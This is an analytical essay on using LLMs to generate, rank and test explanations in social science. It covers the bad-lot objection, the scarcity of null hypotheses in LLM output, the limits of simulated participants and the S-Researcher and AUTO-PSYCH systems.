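Bayes's rule has no separate term for how well a hypothesis explains the data. A good explanation can still have a higher posterior probability because it makes the data more probable, or because its simplicity or fit with what people already know gives it a higher prior. In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober argued that once we know a hypothesis's probability given the data, learning that it would also explain the data is no further evidence for it.

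Defenders of inference to the best explanation point to theories that make the same predictions but do not explain them equally well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, but many philosophers think the evidence warrants believing relativity because it does not posit an ether. A Bayesian can reply that relativity simply had the higher prior probability.

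Douven tested the idea by simulating agents that work out the bias of a coin, some by Bayes's rule and others by a rule that gives a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the tosses. According to a review of his *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the agents with the bonus were typically faster but made more mistakes. Douven argues that speed is sometimes worth the loss of accuracy. That may well be true when researchers are choosing what to test next, but they can usually take longer before publishing a claim about a mechanism.

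### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised an objection that applies to any ranking, however good the score. He and three co-authors restated it in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A ranking compares only the hypotheses that someone has come up with.
2. So it can show at most that one of them, H, is better than the others on the list.
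3. To conclude that H is probably true, one also has to assume that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it.
4. The ranking itself gives no reason to assume this.
5. So the ranking alone does not justify believing H.

Van Fraassen says that our best theory may well be the best of a bad lot, and he leaves it to his opponents to give a reason for thinking otherwise. He does not claim that the truth is usually missing from the candidates.

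In the example above, the beliefs explanation had a probability of 0.70. Now suppose that half of the total probability belongs to explanations that nobody has listed. Beliefs then have 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, reciprocity 0.10 and signalling 0.05. The order is the same and beliefs are still 3.5 times as probable as reciprocity, so nobody could detect the problem from the ranking. But the beliefs explanation is now more likely to be wrong than right. Even an explanation with 0.99 of the listed probability would have only 0.495 of the total. For beliefs to be more likely right than wrong, the listed explanations would have to hold more than 0.5 / 0.70, or about 71 percent, of the total probability.

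The figure of one half is arbitrary. Nobody can calculate the real one, because nobody knows what an unlisted hypothesis predicts.

Kyle Stanford added a historical argument in 2006. Scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory without thinking of a rival that the evidence of the day supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for instance, supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the same parts in the child. He seems not to have considered that parent and child might both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford infers from such cases that scientists are probably still missing rivals of this kind, so we should not believe even our best fundamental theories.

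One reply is that parts of old theories often survive, so scientists can believe those parts and stay cautious about the rest. Likewise, the finding that leaders raise giving will hold whichever mechanism explains it.

### Replies to the argument

*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* distinguishes replies that amend the rule of inference from those that attack the objection itself. An amended rule might require the top-ranked explanation to meet a minimum standard. This helps when every candidate is poor, but not in the harder case, where a false candidate meets the standard and the true one is missing.

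Stathis Psillos argued against the objection in 1996 on the grounds that the theories scientists already accept rule out most hypotheses and may leave only a few that could be true. Ladyman and colleagues answer that the main arguments for believing those theories are themselves inferences to the best explanation, so Psillos assumes what he is trying to defend.

Peter Lipton argued in 1993 that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if at least some of the lists they chose from earlier contained something close to the truth. They rank hypotheses using background theories, which they chose as the best of those earlier lists, and badly mistaken background theories would produce bad rankings. This argument may have some force in a mature science with a record of success. For a new automated system, somebody would first have to show that the rankings are reliable.

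*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) allows the inference only to someone who has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Forming those beliefs usually takes a lot of inquiry, so the inference comes late. By this standard, a system that has just produced its first ten candidates is not yet justified in inferring anything from their order. An LLM also makes more explanations easily available, which arguably raises the standard for anyone with access to one.

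When the true explanation may be missing from the candidates, automated abduction is best used to choose which hypotheses to test rather than which to believe. Peirce used "abduction" in this sense, as Ladyman and colleagues note. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.35 is too unlikely to believe but may be worth testing, and the most probable hypothesis need not be tested first. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) treats the choice as an economic one, in which a model can justify pursuing an idea by raising its expected scientific value or lowering its expected cost.

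A crude calculation shows how cost can change the order. If confirming the right mechanism is worth 100 units, a test of beliefs that costs 30 is worth 0.35 × 100 − 30 = 5. A test of reciprocity might cost only 2, since the experimenter could let a computer draw the leader's gift at random, which leaves followers no generosity to repay. That test is worth 0.10 × 100 − 2 = 8, so reciprocity should be tested first even though it is less probable.

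### What LLMs leave off the list

How serious the problem is depends on what LLMs tend to propose. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this so far. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used an LLM to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded cases where the puzzle or background gave the hypotheses away, then had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

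The scientists who wrote each paper received five of these proposals, chosen to differ from one another. They rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Nineteen of the LLMs answered directly, and their hypotheses for a given paper were very similar, even across LLMs from different companies. Five others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their hypotheses differed more, both from one another and from those of the first group. The study found no robust difference in the range of hypotheses between reasoning models and people. It measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts, so it could count two differently worded accounts of one mechanism as two ideas. All 26 LLMs came out before 2026, and newer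 ones may do better.

Scientists seldom proposed a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Every LLM proposed them even less often, including two research systems, one of which could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that LLMs learn this tendency from the literature, where null results are scarce. By their count, about 77 percent of social science abstracts from 2010 to 2025 contain no null claim.

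A ranking can put a wrong explanation first if the candidates don't include a null hypothesis. For the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", the correct account included the null claim that party makes no difference once one knows who holds the majority. If the candidates had all been reasons why Republicans might favour the phrase, the top-ranked one would have been wrong.

Social scientists rated the LLMs' ideas as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than researchers in the other fields did, although the averages in every field were near the middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues think LLMs do poorly where a field has competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate. Social scientists may also just be harsher judges. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody rated human ideas in the same way. Senior social scientists were especially unwilling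 to adopt the ideas, but seniority made no clear difference to ratings of quality.

The ratings are opinions, and no one tested the ideas. Authors tended to rate a proposal as more probable when it resembled their own hypothesis, which may reflect expertise, attachment to their own ideas, or both. They gave probability about two and a half times as much weight as novelty or feasibility when deciding what to adopt.

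### Automated judges and expert opinion

Bao and colleagues gave three LLMs the same rating task. The correlation between the LLMs' ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35, so the LLMs' ratings accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the authors'. Most of the LLMs' scores fell slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging the LLMs to use the extremes changed little.

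The team also tested whether LLM judges could tell which of two ideas an author had rated as more probable. The best judge was right 55 percent of the time when it scored the ideas separately and 61 percent of the time when it compared them directly. However, LLM judges' choices in direct comparisons could change when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Experts often disagree too. In conference reviews from several fields, two reviewers preferred the same paper about 61 percent of the time.

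An LLM that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Its social science version matched the scientists on 64 percent of pairs for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. This makes it a better model of what scientists like, which is useful for deciding what to show them, but it is not necessarily better at finding the truth. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports on three AI systems that agreed modestly with people's ratings of how well scientific claims would replicate, but none could distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not.

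### What is likely and what is worthwhile

Khosrowi doubts whether systems that predict discoveries or recommend projects should set the order of research at all. One such system, SciMuse, produced 4,400 research ideas, which 110 research group leaders rated by how interesting they found them. Its developers then trained models to predict such ratings for new ideas.

His main objection is that developers infer "scientists should work on this" from "scientists will probably work on this". Whether two ideas appear together in a paper depends on funding, fashion and personal connections as well as merit, so a model that predicts this accurately has to pick up all of these influences. Ranking mechanisms by how likely social scientists are to publish on them would therefore let the scarcity of published null results influence which studies are run next.

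Recommendations also change what they predict. Developers can check such a system against past research before anyone uses it, but once scientists follow its advice, its predictions may come true only because people acted on them. According to Khosrowi, the system may speed up work that people would have done anyway, add worthwhile projects they would have missed, or steer them away from poor ones. It may also lead them into poor projects or crowd out good ones that only people would have thought of. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what scientists would have done without the system, and he thinks that may take experiments on research itself.

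He also doubts that these systems can suggest radically new concepts, and argues that judging what matters requires social and moral values. He objects to a compromise in which people set the goals and the system ranks projects by how well they serve those goals, because goals often change as research goes on.

Khosrowi acknowledges that wide adoption is still speculative, and he has no measurements of how much such systems affect the direction of science. His worry about values also applies less when a researcher has already chosen the pattern to explain. A researcher studying why followers copy leaders still has to decide which mechanism to test first, but much of that decision depends on how probable each mechanism is and how much it costs to test.

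### What a longer list would repair

The simplest remedy is to ask the same LLM again. If it proposes a certain mechanism with probability p each time, the chance that the mechanism appears at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an LLM has a one in 1,000 chance of proposing an idea on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of proposing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in 100,000, that figure falls to 1 percent. Repetition therefore recovers ideas that the LLM seldom proposes but helps little with ideas that it almost never proposes. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent attempts produced fewer surprises than tree searches, in which each new proposal builds on earlier results. Repeating a whole inquiry can also help, since separate runs of AUTO-PSYCH ended in different theories. But a longer list of candidates makes it more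 likely that a false hypothesis will rank first by chance.

Using several LLMs helps to the extent that they miss different hypotheses. Adding a reasoning model increases variety more than adding another model that answers directly, but none of the 26 LLMs made up for the others' lack of null hypotheses. In a simulation of a whole research field, Bao and colleagues divide each study's error into a part specific to that study and a part shared by all studies that rely on AI. Pooling many studies shrinks the first part but not the second. The same applies to pooling LLMs that learned from the same literature. Directly instructing the LLMs to write a null hypothesis for every candidate would probably help more than adding another model.

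People can contribute rival explanations from fieldwork, failed studies or another discipline, although they have blind spots too, as Stanford's history shows. Suppose a colleague who knows the Bolivian villages suggests status as an explanation of the leader effect, and status accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50 probability previously assigned to unlisted explanations. An experiment then rules out status, with a result that all the other explanations, listed or not, predicted equally well.

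| Explanation | List assumed complete | Half unlisted | Status added | Status eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Signalling | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Status | – | – | 0.30 | 0 |
| Not listed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Adding status to the list of explanations leaves the probability of beliefs at 0.35, because thinking of a rival explanation is not evidence for or against the leading one. But it gives the researchers a specific explanation to test. The probability of beliefs rises to 0.50 only after the experiment.

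## Testing a cooperation mechanism on simulated people and then on real ones

Each participant in a human experiment costs money, so a team with ten candidate mechanisms can seldom test them all on people. A cheaper first test uses simulated participants, which are LLMs prompted to answer or act as a person in a study would. Wang and colleagues ran both tests in their S-Researcher study of leaders and followers. The value of their simulated test depends on how closely the simulated participants resemble real people.

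### Experiments without people

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes an early system that proposes hypotheses about social life and tests them on simulated participants. The user only has to describe a situation, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". GPT-4 then lists the people involved, an outcome and some possible causes. For the mug, the outcome was whether the two made a deal, and the possible causes were the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's emotional attachment to the mug.

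The system turns these into a structural causal model, a set of equations that state which variables cause which. The mug needs only one:

deal = a + b₁ × budget + b₂ × lowest price + b₃ × attachment + error

Each b is how much the outcome would change if someone raised the corresponding cause by one unit and left the others alone. Most of the experiment follows from the equation. To estimate b₁, the system has to vary the budget, so it prompts LLM buyers with different budgets, has them bargain with LLM sellers, and afterwards asks whether they made a deal. The equation also determines the statistical analysis before the system collects any data. An LLM also makes the few remaining practical choices, such as who speaks first and when a conversation is over.

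Simulated sellers who were less attached to the mug made more deals, and both sides' price limits also affected whether they reached a deal. In a simulated bail hearing, the judge set lower bail for a remorseful defendant and higher bail for one with a long criminal record, but the number of cases the judge had already heard made no difference. In an art auction, the final price was close to the second-highest bidder's limit, as auction theory predicts. Manning and colleagues concede that none of these results is counterintuitive.

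They also asked GPT-4 to predict the coefficients without running the simulations. It mostly got the direction right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large. Simulating the participants therefore yields information that asking the LLM directly does not, but that information is about simulated people. The team could compare the simulated auction with theory and with earlier findings on real auctions, but it ran none of the four experiments on human participants. The simulated judge's leniency towards remorse is therefore still only a hypothesis about real judges.

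### How often simulated people behave like real ones

Researchers usually check simulated participants by repeating published experiments on them. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments using three LLMs (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3). The simulated participants reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, meaning the average effects of a single factor, but the simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones. When the original study had found no effect, the simulated participants showed a significant one 68 to 83 percent of the time.

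Those last figures make simulation a poor filter. Suppose a team screens 100 candidate effects, of which 50 are real. If simulated participants show 77 percent of the real effects and 75 percent of the unreal ones, about 39 real and 38 unreal effects will pass. Each candidate that passes has a 51 percent chance of being real, compared with 50 percent before the screening. This calculation probably understates the value of simulation a little, because some of the original studies may have missed real effects, as small studies of leadership have, and a hypothesis that predicts a direction is less likely to be confirmed by chance. Even so, a significant effect among simulated participants is weak evidence that people would show it too.

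Simulated participants reproduce interactions less reliably than main effects. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. Cui and colleagues reproduced 46 to 63 percent of interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which repeated published experiments on media effects, reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 27 percent of interactions. Tests of mechanisms often depend on interactions. Jack and Recalde's test of signalling in Bolivia, for example, compared a leader's influence on informed and uninformed people.

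Larger LLMs tend to do better at replicating experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 LLMs on nine laboratory experiments on business operations. A small version of the LLM Qwen replicated three of the experiments, while a version about ten times its size replicated seven. Nearly all of the LLMs failed to replicate at least one.

Agreement with human results can also be too easy to achieve. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4 predictions that the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues had released for 70 American survey experiments. Across 156 comparisons, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81. Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 had 58 matches. Always predicting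 no effect produced 72, because many of the human effects were small.

The zero rule also got 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches. A predictor as noisy as GPT-4, but with no response at all to the treatments, would be expected to get fewer than two of the other 16. So GPT-4's predictions do contain information about what works, but much less than the number of matches suggests.

Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of a newer LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They re-created an experiment on 4,003 Americans, some of whom read that 79 percent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. They used simulated participants, each based on one real respondent's earlier answers. The message hardly changed intentions to speak up about the climate among either the real participants (0.007 standard deviations) or the simulated ones (0.028). The zero rule, which predicts no effect, would have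 matched this result too.

The message did change people's beliefs about other Americans, by 0.351 standard deviations. Simulated participants' beliefs moved by only 0.065. The researchers singled out this comparison after seeing the results, but the gap is large. The simulation would have seemed accurate to someone who looked only at intentions, but it mostly missed the change in beliefs. This kind of error would be serious for a researcher who suspects that leaders work by changing what followers expect of others.

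Games in which players respond to one another are another difficult area. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare LLMs with people in strategic games, and each reports at least one measurable difference. In one study that included a public goods game, the LLMs were on average more cooperative than people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports on repeated public goods games in which players could punish one another. Some LLMs built up cooperation, others let it collapse, and the rest gave a fixed amount or swung back and forth.

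Changing the LLM that simulates people can even reverse an effect. In another experiment that Shao and colleagues rebuilt, groups of five people pooled what they knew, and an LLM facilitator raised the number of facts they brought up by 2.9 out of 30. When LLMs simulated the group members, the facilitator raised the number by 1.0 with Claude Sonnet and by 1.4 with Qwen, but lowered it by 1.8 with Mistral.

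Simulated effects are often too large, so some researchers propose using them only to rank treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that measuring how coarse they are requires comparing them with human data. Bickley, an economist, notes in a commentary on Ashokkumar's study that averaging LLM predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

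### A leader who chose and a leader who had no choice

Wang and colleagues asked S-Researcher how the amount a leader gives and the intent followers perceive behind it together affect followers' cooperation. The system designed a public goods game like Gächter and Renner's, but with 10 tokens for each of the four players instead of 20. Tokens put into the shared project are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the players, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, as in Gächter and Renner's game.

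If the leader and all three followers each give 8 tokens, everyone ends with 14.8. If one follower gives nothing while the others give 8, that follower ends with 19.6. If only the leader gives 8, the leader ends with 5.2 and each follower with 13.2. These payoffs are the same whether or not the leader had a choice.

In the six conditions, the leader gives 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or because the rules require that amount. Followers see the amount and whether the leader chose it, then decide what to give. Each follower takes part in only one condition. The amount and the leader's freedom to choose it vary separately, so the researchers can estimate how much each one matters. The article does not explain how a gift can be voluntary when the experimenters have fixed its size. This is harmless in a simulation, but real followers may doubt what they are told about the leader.

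S-Researcher built the simulation by writing the differences between conditions into the simulated participants' profiles, mapping which actions trigger which others, and generating the program from that map. When the team tested this procedure on 50 social science scenarios, experts rated the programs about 4.2 out of 5 on average. Most of the errors were logical, such as a variable with no starting value.

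A person had already named both factors in the question, so S-Researcher did not have to come up with them. Coming up with such ideas is the part of abduction that Frankfurt found missing from Peirce's schema. The system designed the experiment and interpreted the results.

### What simulated and real followers gave

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 followers in each condition and repeated the simulation three times. The followers gave more when the leader gave more. They also gave somewhat more when the leader had no choice, at all three amounts. The team then ran the experiment with 120 people over three rounds and found the same two patterns. These are the coefficients for each factor:

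| Factor | Simulated followers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the leader's gift | 0.794 | 0.491 |
| Forced rather than voluntary gift | 0.104 | 0.251 |

The article does not state the units of the coefficients. If they are tokens, a leader who gave 8 instead of 2 raised simulated followers' gifts by about 4.8 tokens and people's by about 2.9, while forcing the leader added 0.1 and 0.25 tokens. If they are standard deviations, the coefficients for simulated followers and people are less directly comparable, because the same effect looks larger when gifts vary less. The ratio of the two coefficients within each group avoids this problem if the team analysed both data sets in the same way. The coefficient for the size of the leader's gift was 7.6 times the one for forcing the leader among simulated followers, but only about twice as large among people. The simulation got both directions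 right but badly underestimated how much intent matters relative to the amount.

Simulated followers were also too similar to one another. Wang and colleagues report that their LLM participants' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's and fell into more extreme patterns. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) describes a similar problem in surveys, where simulated respondents make some answers look nearly universal. When participants hardly differ, even a tiny difference between conditions can be statistically significant. The simulated effect of forcing the leader was significant, for example, although Wang and colleagues describe it as near zero.

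Repeating the simulation three times does little to show whether people would behave the same way. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with 21 simulated data sets. According to a summary of their findings on a research network's blog, *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), simulated samples can reproduce their own earlier results well without reproducing people's answers equally well. Agreement across three runs shows that the LLM is consistent. A run with a different LLM would be more informative, especially since LLMs play public goods games so differently from one another. Wang and colleagues do not name the LLM that played the followers, though they list checks across several LLMs among the improvements their system needs.

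They describe the human experiment in a single paragraph, which leaves out how they recruited, paid and assigned the participants and whether they preregistered the study. If the 120 people were spread evenly over the six conditions, each condition would have had 20. If they played in groups of four, each condition would have had only five groups, and so five independent observations, and fewer than 20 followers. An experiment this small can detect a strong effect of the leader's gift, but it gives only a rough estimate of a weaker effect, such as that of intent.

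Wang and colleagues say that a larger sample would be better. They also recommend human participants for research on differences between people, unusual behaviour or sensitivity to intentions. By that advice, half of the question they gave S-Researcher needed human participants from the start. They add that their case studies mostly concern deliberate reasoning, and that behaviour driven by emotion or culture may be harder to simulate.

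### A correlation across six averages

The article's main evidence that the human experiment confirmed the simulation is a correlation of 0.915. Wang and colleagues calculated the average gift in each of the six conditions, once for simulated followers and once for people, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation is therefore based on six data points, regardless of how many people and LLMs took part.

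A standard way to find the uncertainty is to transform the correlation r into a quantity z that is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.56

With n data points, the standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), which is 0.58 for the six conditions. The 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.43 to 2.69, which corresponds to correlations from 0.40 to 0.99. This interval is only approximate, because the conditions were chosen rather than randomly sampled, but it shows that the data are compatible with anything from moderate to nearly perfect agreement.

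Even a precise correlation would provide little evidence about intent. Followers give more when leaders give more, and this pattern dominates the six averages, so any predictor that includes it will correlate highly with the human data. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for two predictors. One uses the leader's gift but ignores whether the leader had a choice, and the other exactly reverses the effect of intent.

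| Condition | Invented human average | Gift only | Intent reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, voluntary | 3.0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 tokens, forced | 3.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 5 tokens, voluntary | 4.2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 5 tokens, forced | 5.0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 8 tokens, voluntary | 5.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 8 tokens, forced | 6.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Correlation with human averages | | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The predictor that ignores intent reaches a correlation of 0.94, slightly higher than S-Researcher's simulation reached with the real data. The one that has intent backwards still reaches 0.78. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulation could double every effect and score just as well. Like the predictor that ignores intent, Shao and colleagues' zero rule shows how much agreement is possible without the part of the explanation in question.

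Simulated followers and people both gave more under forced leaders than under voluntary ones at all three amounts. This agreement is better evidence for the simulation than the correlation is. But the simulation had an even chance of matching the direction of each difference by luck, and the three differences probably have a common cause, so they hardly count as three separate successes.

### Anchoring, blame and their rivals

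Wang and colleagues call the main mechanism "behavioral anchoring", meaning that followers' gifts depend mostly on the size of the leader's gift. This definition nearly restates the result. In psychology, anchoring usually means that a number people have just seen pulls their judgement towards it. That would be a mechanism, but other mechanisms predict the same pattern.

One possible explanation is conditional cooperation, a wish to match what others give or seem likely to give. A dislike of inequality could also explain the behavior. Eisenkopf and Kölpin model followers who dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Once the leader has given, followers face one fewer player who might take advantage of them, so they are more willing to give.

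All of these explanations predict larger gifts after a larger gift from the leader, whether or not the leader had a choice. To separate them, an experimenter could show followers a random number that is nobody's gift. The number should still influence followers if they are anchoring in the psychologist's sense, but followers who want to match others have no reason to follow it. Gächter and Renner's method of paying followers to estimate what the others will give would also help. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison.

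To explain why followers give more under forced leaders, they suggest a penalty for stinginess. A leader who chooses to give little looks selfish, and followers respond by giving less. Followers can't blame a leader who had to give that amount, so they are more willing to cooperate. If this were the whole explanation, the gap in followers' gifts between forced and voluntary leaders should be widest when the leader gives 2 tokens. At 8 tokens it should shrink or reverse, because a leader who chooses to give 8 out of 10 looks generous.

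In the human experiment, the gap instead widened at 5 and 8 tokens. This is evidence against the penalty explanation, although with so few people in each condition, the change could be due to chance. Perhaps followers took a compulsory amount as a hint about how much the experimenters expected everyone to give. That would raise gifts most when the amount was high, which fits the widening gap better, but nobody has tested this explanation either. The same system designed the experiment and interpreted the simulation, and it included no alternative to the penalty explanation in either.

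The team did compare rival explanations in another case study, on why some pupils get more attention from teachers. S-Researcher proposed three hypotheses: teachers favour pupils who express themselves well, those with good grades, or those from better-off families. It simulated 221 classrooms under each hypothesis, using the profiles of pupils in a large Chinese survey. The simulated rankings of pupils by attention correlated with the survey rankings at 0.152, 0.122 and 0.113 respectively.

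Expression did slightly better than the other two hypotheses, but all three simulations predicted attention poorly. A direct analysis of the survey separated the hypotheses much more clearly. Communication skills accounted for 12.1 percent of the variation in attention, compared with 0.6 percent for grades and 0.4 percent for family background. The choice between the explanations therefore rests mainly on correlations in the survey data, and teachers' attention may also improve a pupil's communication skills.

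Outside experts had similar reservations about S-Researcher's work. Three of them gave its report on the public goods game an average score of 3.82 out of 5. Across the three case studies, reviewers often praised the clear questions and logical structure, but complained of shallow theory, little engagement with earlier research and a lack of robustness checks. Some also thought the reports had not fully translated key concepts into things a study can vary or measure.

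### Volunteers and conscripts in earlier experiments

The main finding was already known. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a review that Wang and colleagues cite, found that followers give on average about 79 percent of what the leader gives. An LLM may well have learned this from such literature, so the fact that simulated followers reproduced it is weak evidence that they could predict an unfamiliar pattern.

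Earlier experiments on voluntary and imposed leaders seem to contradict the other finding. In *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008), German students played in groups of four, with 25 tokens per round and the same return of 0.4 per token. In some groups, anyone could become the leader by giving first within 60 seconds. In others, the experimenters imposed the leader, copying the order of leaders from the volunteer groups so that the two sets would differ only in whether leaders had volunteered.

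Over the first 16 rounds, players gave an average of 15.70 tokens in the 17 groups with volunteer leaders, 8.74 in the 14 groups with imposed leaders, and 10.04 in the 14 groups with no leader, so imposing a leader did not raise contributions. *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games* (Rivas and Sutter, 2011) also reports significantly higher contributions with volunteer leaders, and *To lead or not to lead* describes groups with voluntary leaders outperforming groups with involuntary ones.

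These experiments do not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because only Wang and colleagues fixed how much leaders gave. Rivas and Sutter's imposed leaders had to go first but could give whatever they liked. People who volunteer to go first may be more generous, and followers tend to match generosity, so groups with volunteers could give more even if followers did not care whether the leader had volunteered. Wang and colleagues' design removes this difference in generosity by having forced and voluntary leaders give the same amount.

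For a charity deciding whether to appoint someone to donate first or wait for a volunteer, Rivas and Sutter's experiments favour the volunteer. Wang and colleagues' result applies when the size of the first donation is already settled and the charity is deciding only whether to tell other donors that the first donor had no choice. It isn't a reason to prefer appointed leaders in general.

The human data do add something about reciprocity. Followers might respond to a leader's good intentions or to the outcome, meaning how much the leader has given up. Eisenkopf and Kölpin point out that the usual game cannot separate the two, because a leader who gives more also appears to mean well. They recommend changing the leader's options so that the same gift seems kind in one condition and unkind in another, and they knew of no study that had done this in enough detail.

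Forcing the leader comes close to that, since a compulsory gift expresses no intention. People in the experiment gave more after larger gifts, and the widening gap implies that this pattern was at least as strong under forced leaders as under voluntary ones. If followers were only repaying kindness, the size of a compulsory gift should have made no difference. The result counts against intention-based reciprocity as the main explanation of the leader effect, and leaves conditional cooperation, a dislike of inequality and anchoring as possible explanations. It comes from one small experiment that Wang and colleagues describe only briefly, so it needs replication with more groups in each condition.

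## Systems that run their own experiments on people

S-Researcher designed and simulated a public goods experiment, which Wang and colleagues then ran on people. Some newer systems also recruit the participants and use their answers to revise a theory and design the next experiment. Researchers were running such cycles by hand before LLMs could take part in them.

### A loop run by researchers

In *Networked experiments and modeling for producing collective identity*, Cedeno-Mieles, Hu and colleagues (2020) studied how strangers come to feel part of a group. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a five-minute word game. Players formed words from their own letters and from letters requested from their neighbours in a network. The more words the team formed, the more its members earned. To measure collective identity, the researchers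 then had each player drag a small circle representing the self towards a large circle representing the team.

The researchers expected success to lead to cohesion. The first round had 18 sessions and 87 players, each with two neighbours. The number of words formed did not correlate significantly with measured identity. The number of interactions between players correlated with it more strongly.

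The team also built a computer model of the players, in which each player's next action depended on their previous action and the state of the game. Fitted to games with two neighbours, the model predicted that having more neighbours would not increase the number of letters a player received. This seemed implausible, so the team included games with up to eight neighbours in the second round. Identity scores rose with the number of neighbours, even beyond four, where the number of interactions levelled off.

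The evidence on success is weaker than the evidence on neighbours because the researchers varied the number of neighbours from game to game but only observed how many words players formed. With 87 players, they could easily have missed a weak correlation. It is also unclear why having more neighbours should raise identity. But the model's odd prediction was useful because it suggested the next experiment. People still wrote every hypothesis, built every model and chose every experiment.

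### How AUTO-PSYCH works

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave most of those jobs to LLM-based components. They studied why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. A fair coin is equally likely to produce HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH, but the second looks more random to most people. In each trial, a participant sees two sequences of up to eight flips and picks the one that looks more random.

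The Stanford team started the system with four theories, simplified from published ones:

- People find a sequence less random if they could describe it briefly, for example because it repeats or has long runs.
- People judge whether a fair coin or some more regular process is likelier to have produced the sequence.
- People check whether the longest run is typical of what a fair coin would show within their limited memory span.
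- People compare the sequence with a mental prototype of a random one, which has a certain share of heads and switches between heads and tails at a certain rate.

Each theory takes the form of a probabilistic program. Given two sequences, the program returns the probability that a participant will choose the one on the left. A typical program calculates how random each sequence seems, R, and then:

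P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s × (R_left − R_right) + b)))

The parameter s measures how strongly choices follow perceived randomness, and b allows for a habit of choosing one side. The theories differ mainly in how they calculate R.

A round of the inquiry has five steps:

1. From the second round on, a theorist component adds at least one new theory to the list. It has to state a single mechanism in plain English before it writes the program. Early versions of the system produced programs that blended many rules of thumb and expressed no particular hypothesis, so the instructions now forbid blends.
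2. A design component writes 100 to 300 candidate pairs of sequences. A program scores them by how well they should separate the theories, and 32 go into the experiment.
3. Another component puts the pairs into a fixed web page template, publishes the page and recruits 40 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants.
4. The system refits every theory to all the answers so far. It ranks the theories by how well they predict answers left out of the fitting, with a small penalty for each line of code.
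5. A critic component proposes eight statistics on which the leading theory may fail, such as how people respond to sequences that switch often. It simulates data from the theory and checks whether the real value would be unusual. The theorist sees the failures and writes new programs. After two passes, the best program joins the list for the next round.

The fifth step closely resembles Peirce's schema. The critic looks for a fact that would be surprising if the leading theory were true, and the theorist proposes a mechanism that would make that fact expected.

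Participants took about three and a half minutes and earned one dollar. Each experiment finished collecting data within 25 to 48 minutes.

### Choosing questions that separate the theories

The score in the second step is the expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about which listed theory is right. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. It is 1 bit for two equally likely theories and 0 when one of them is certain. For a candidate pair c:

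EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) × H(M | r, c)

H(M) is the entropy over the theories before the answer. For each possible answer r, the sum adds the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories, times the entropy that would remain after it.

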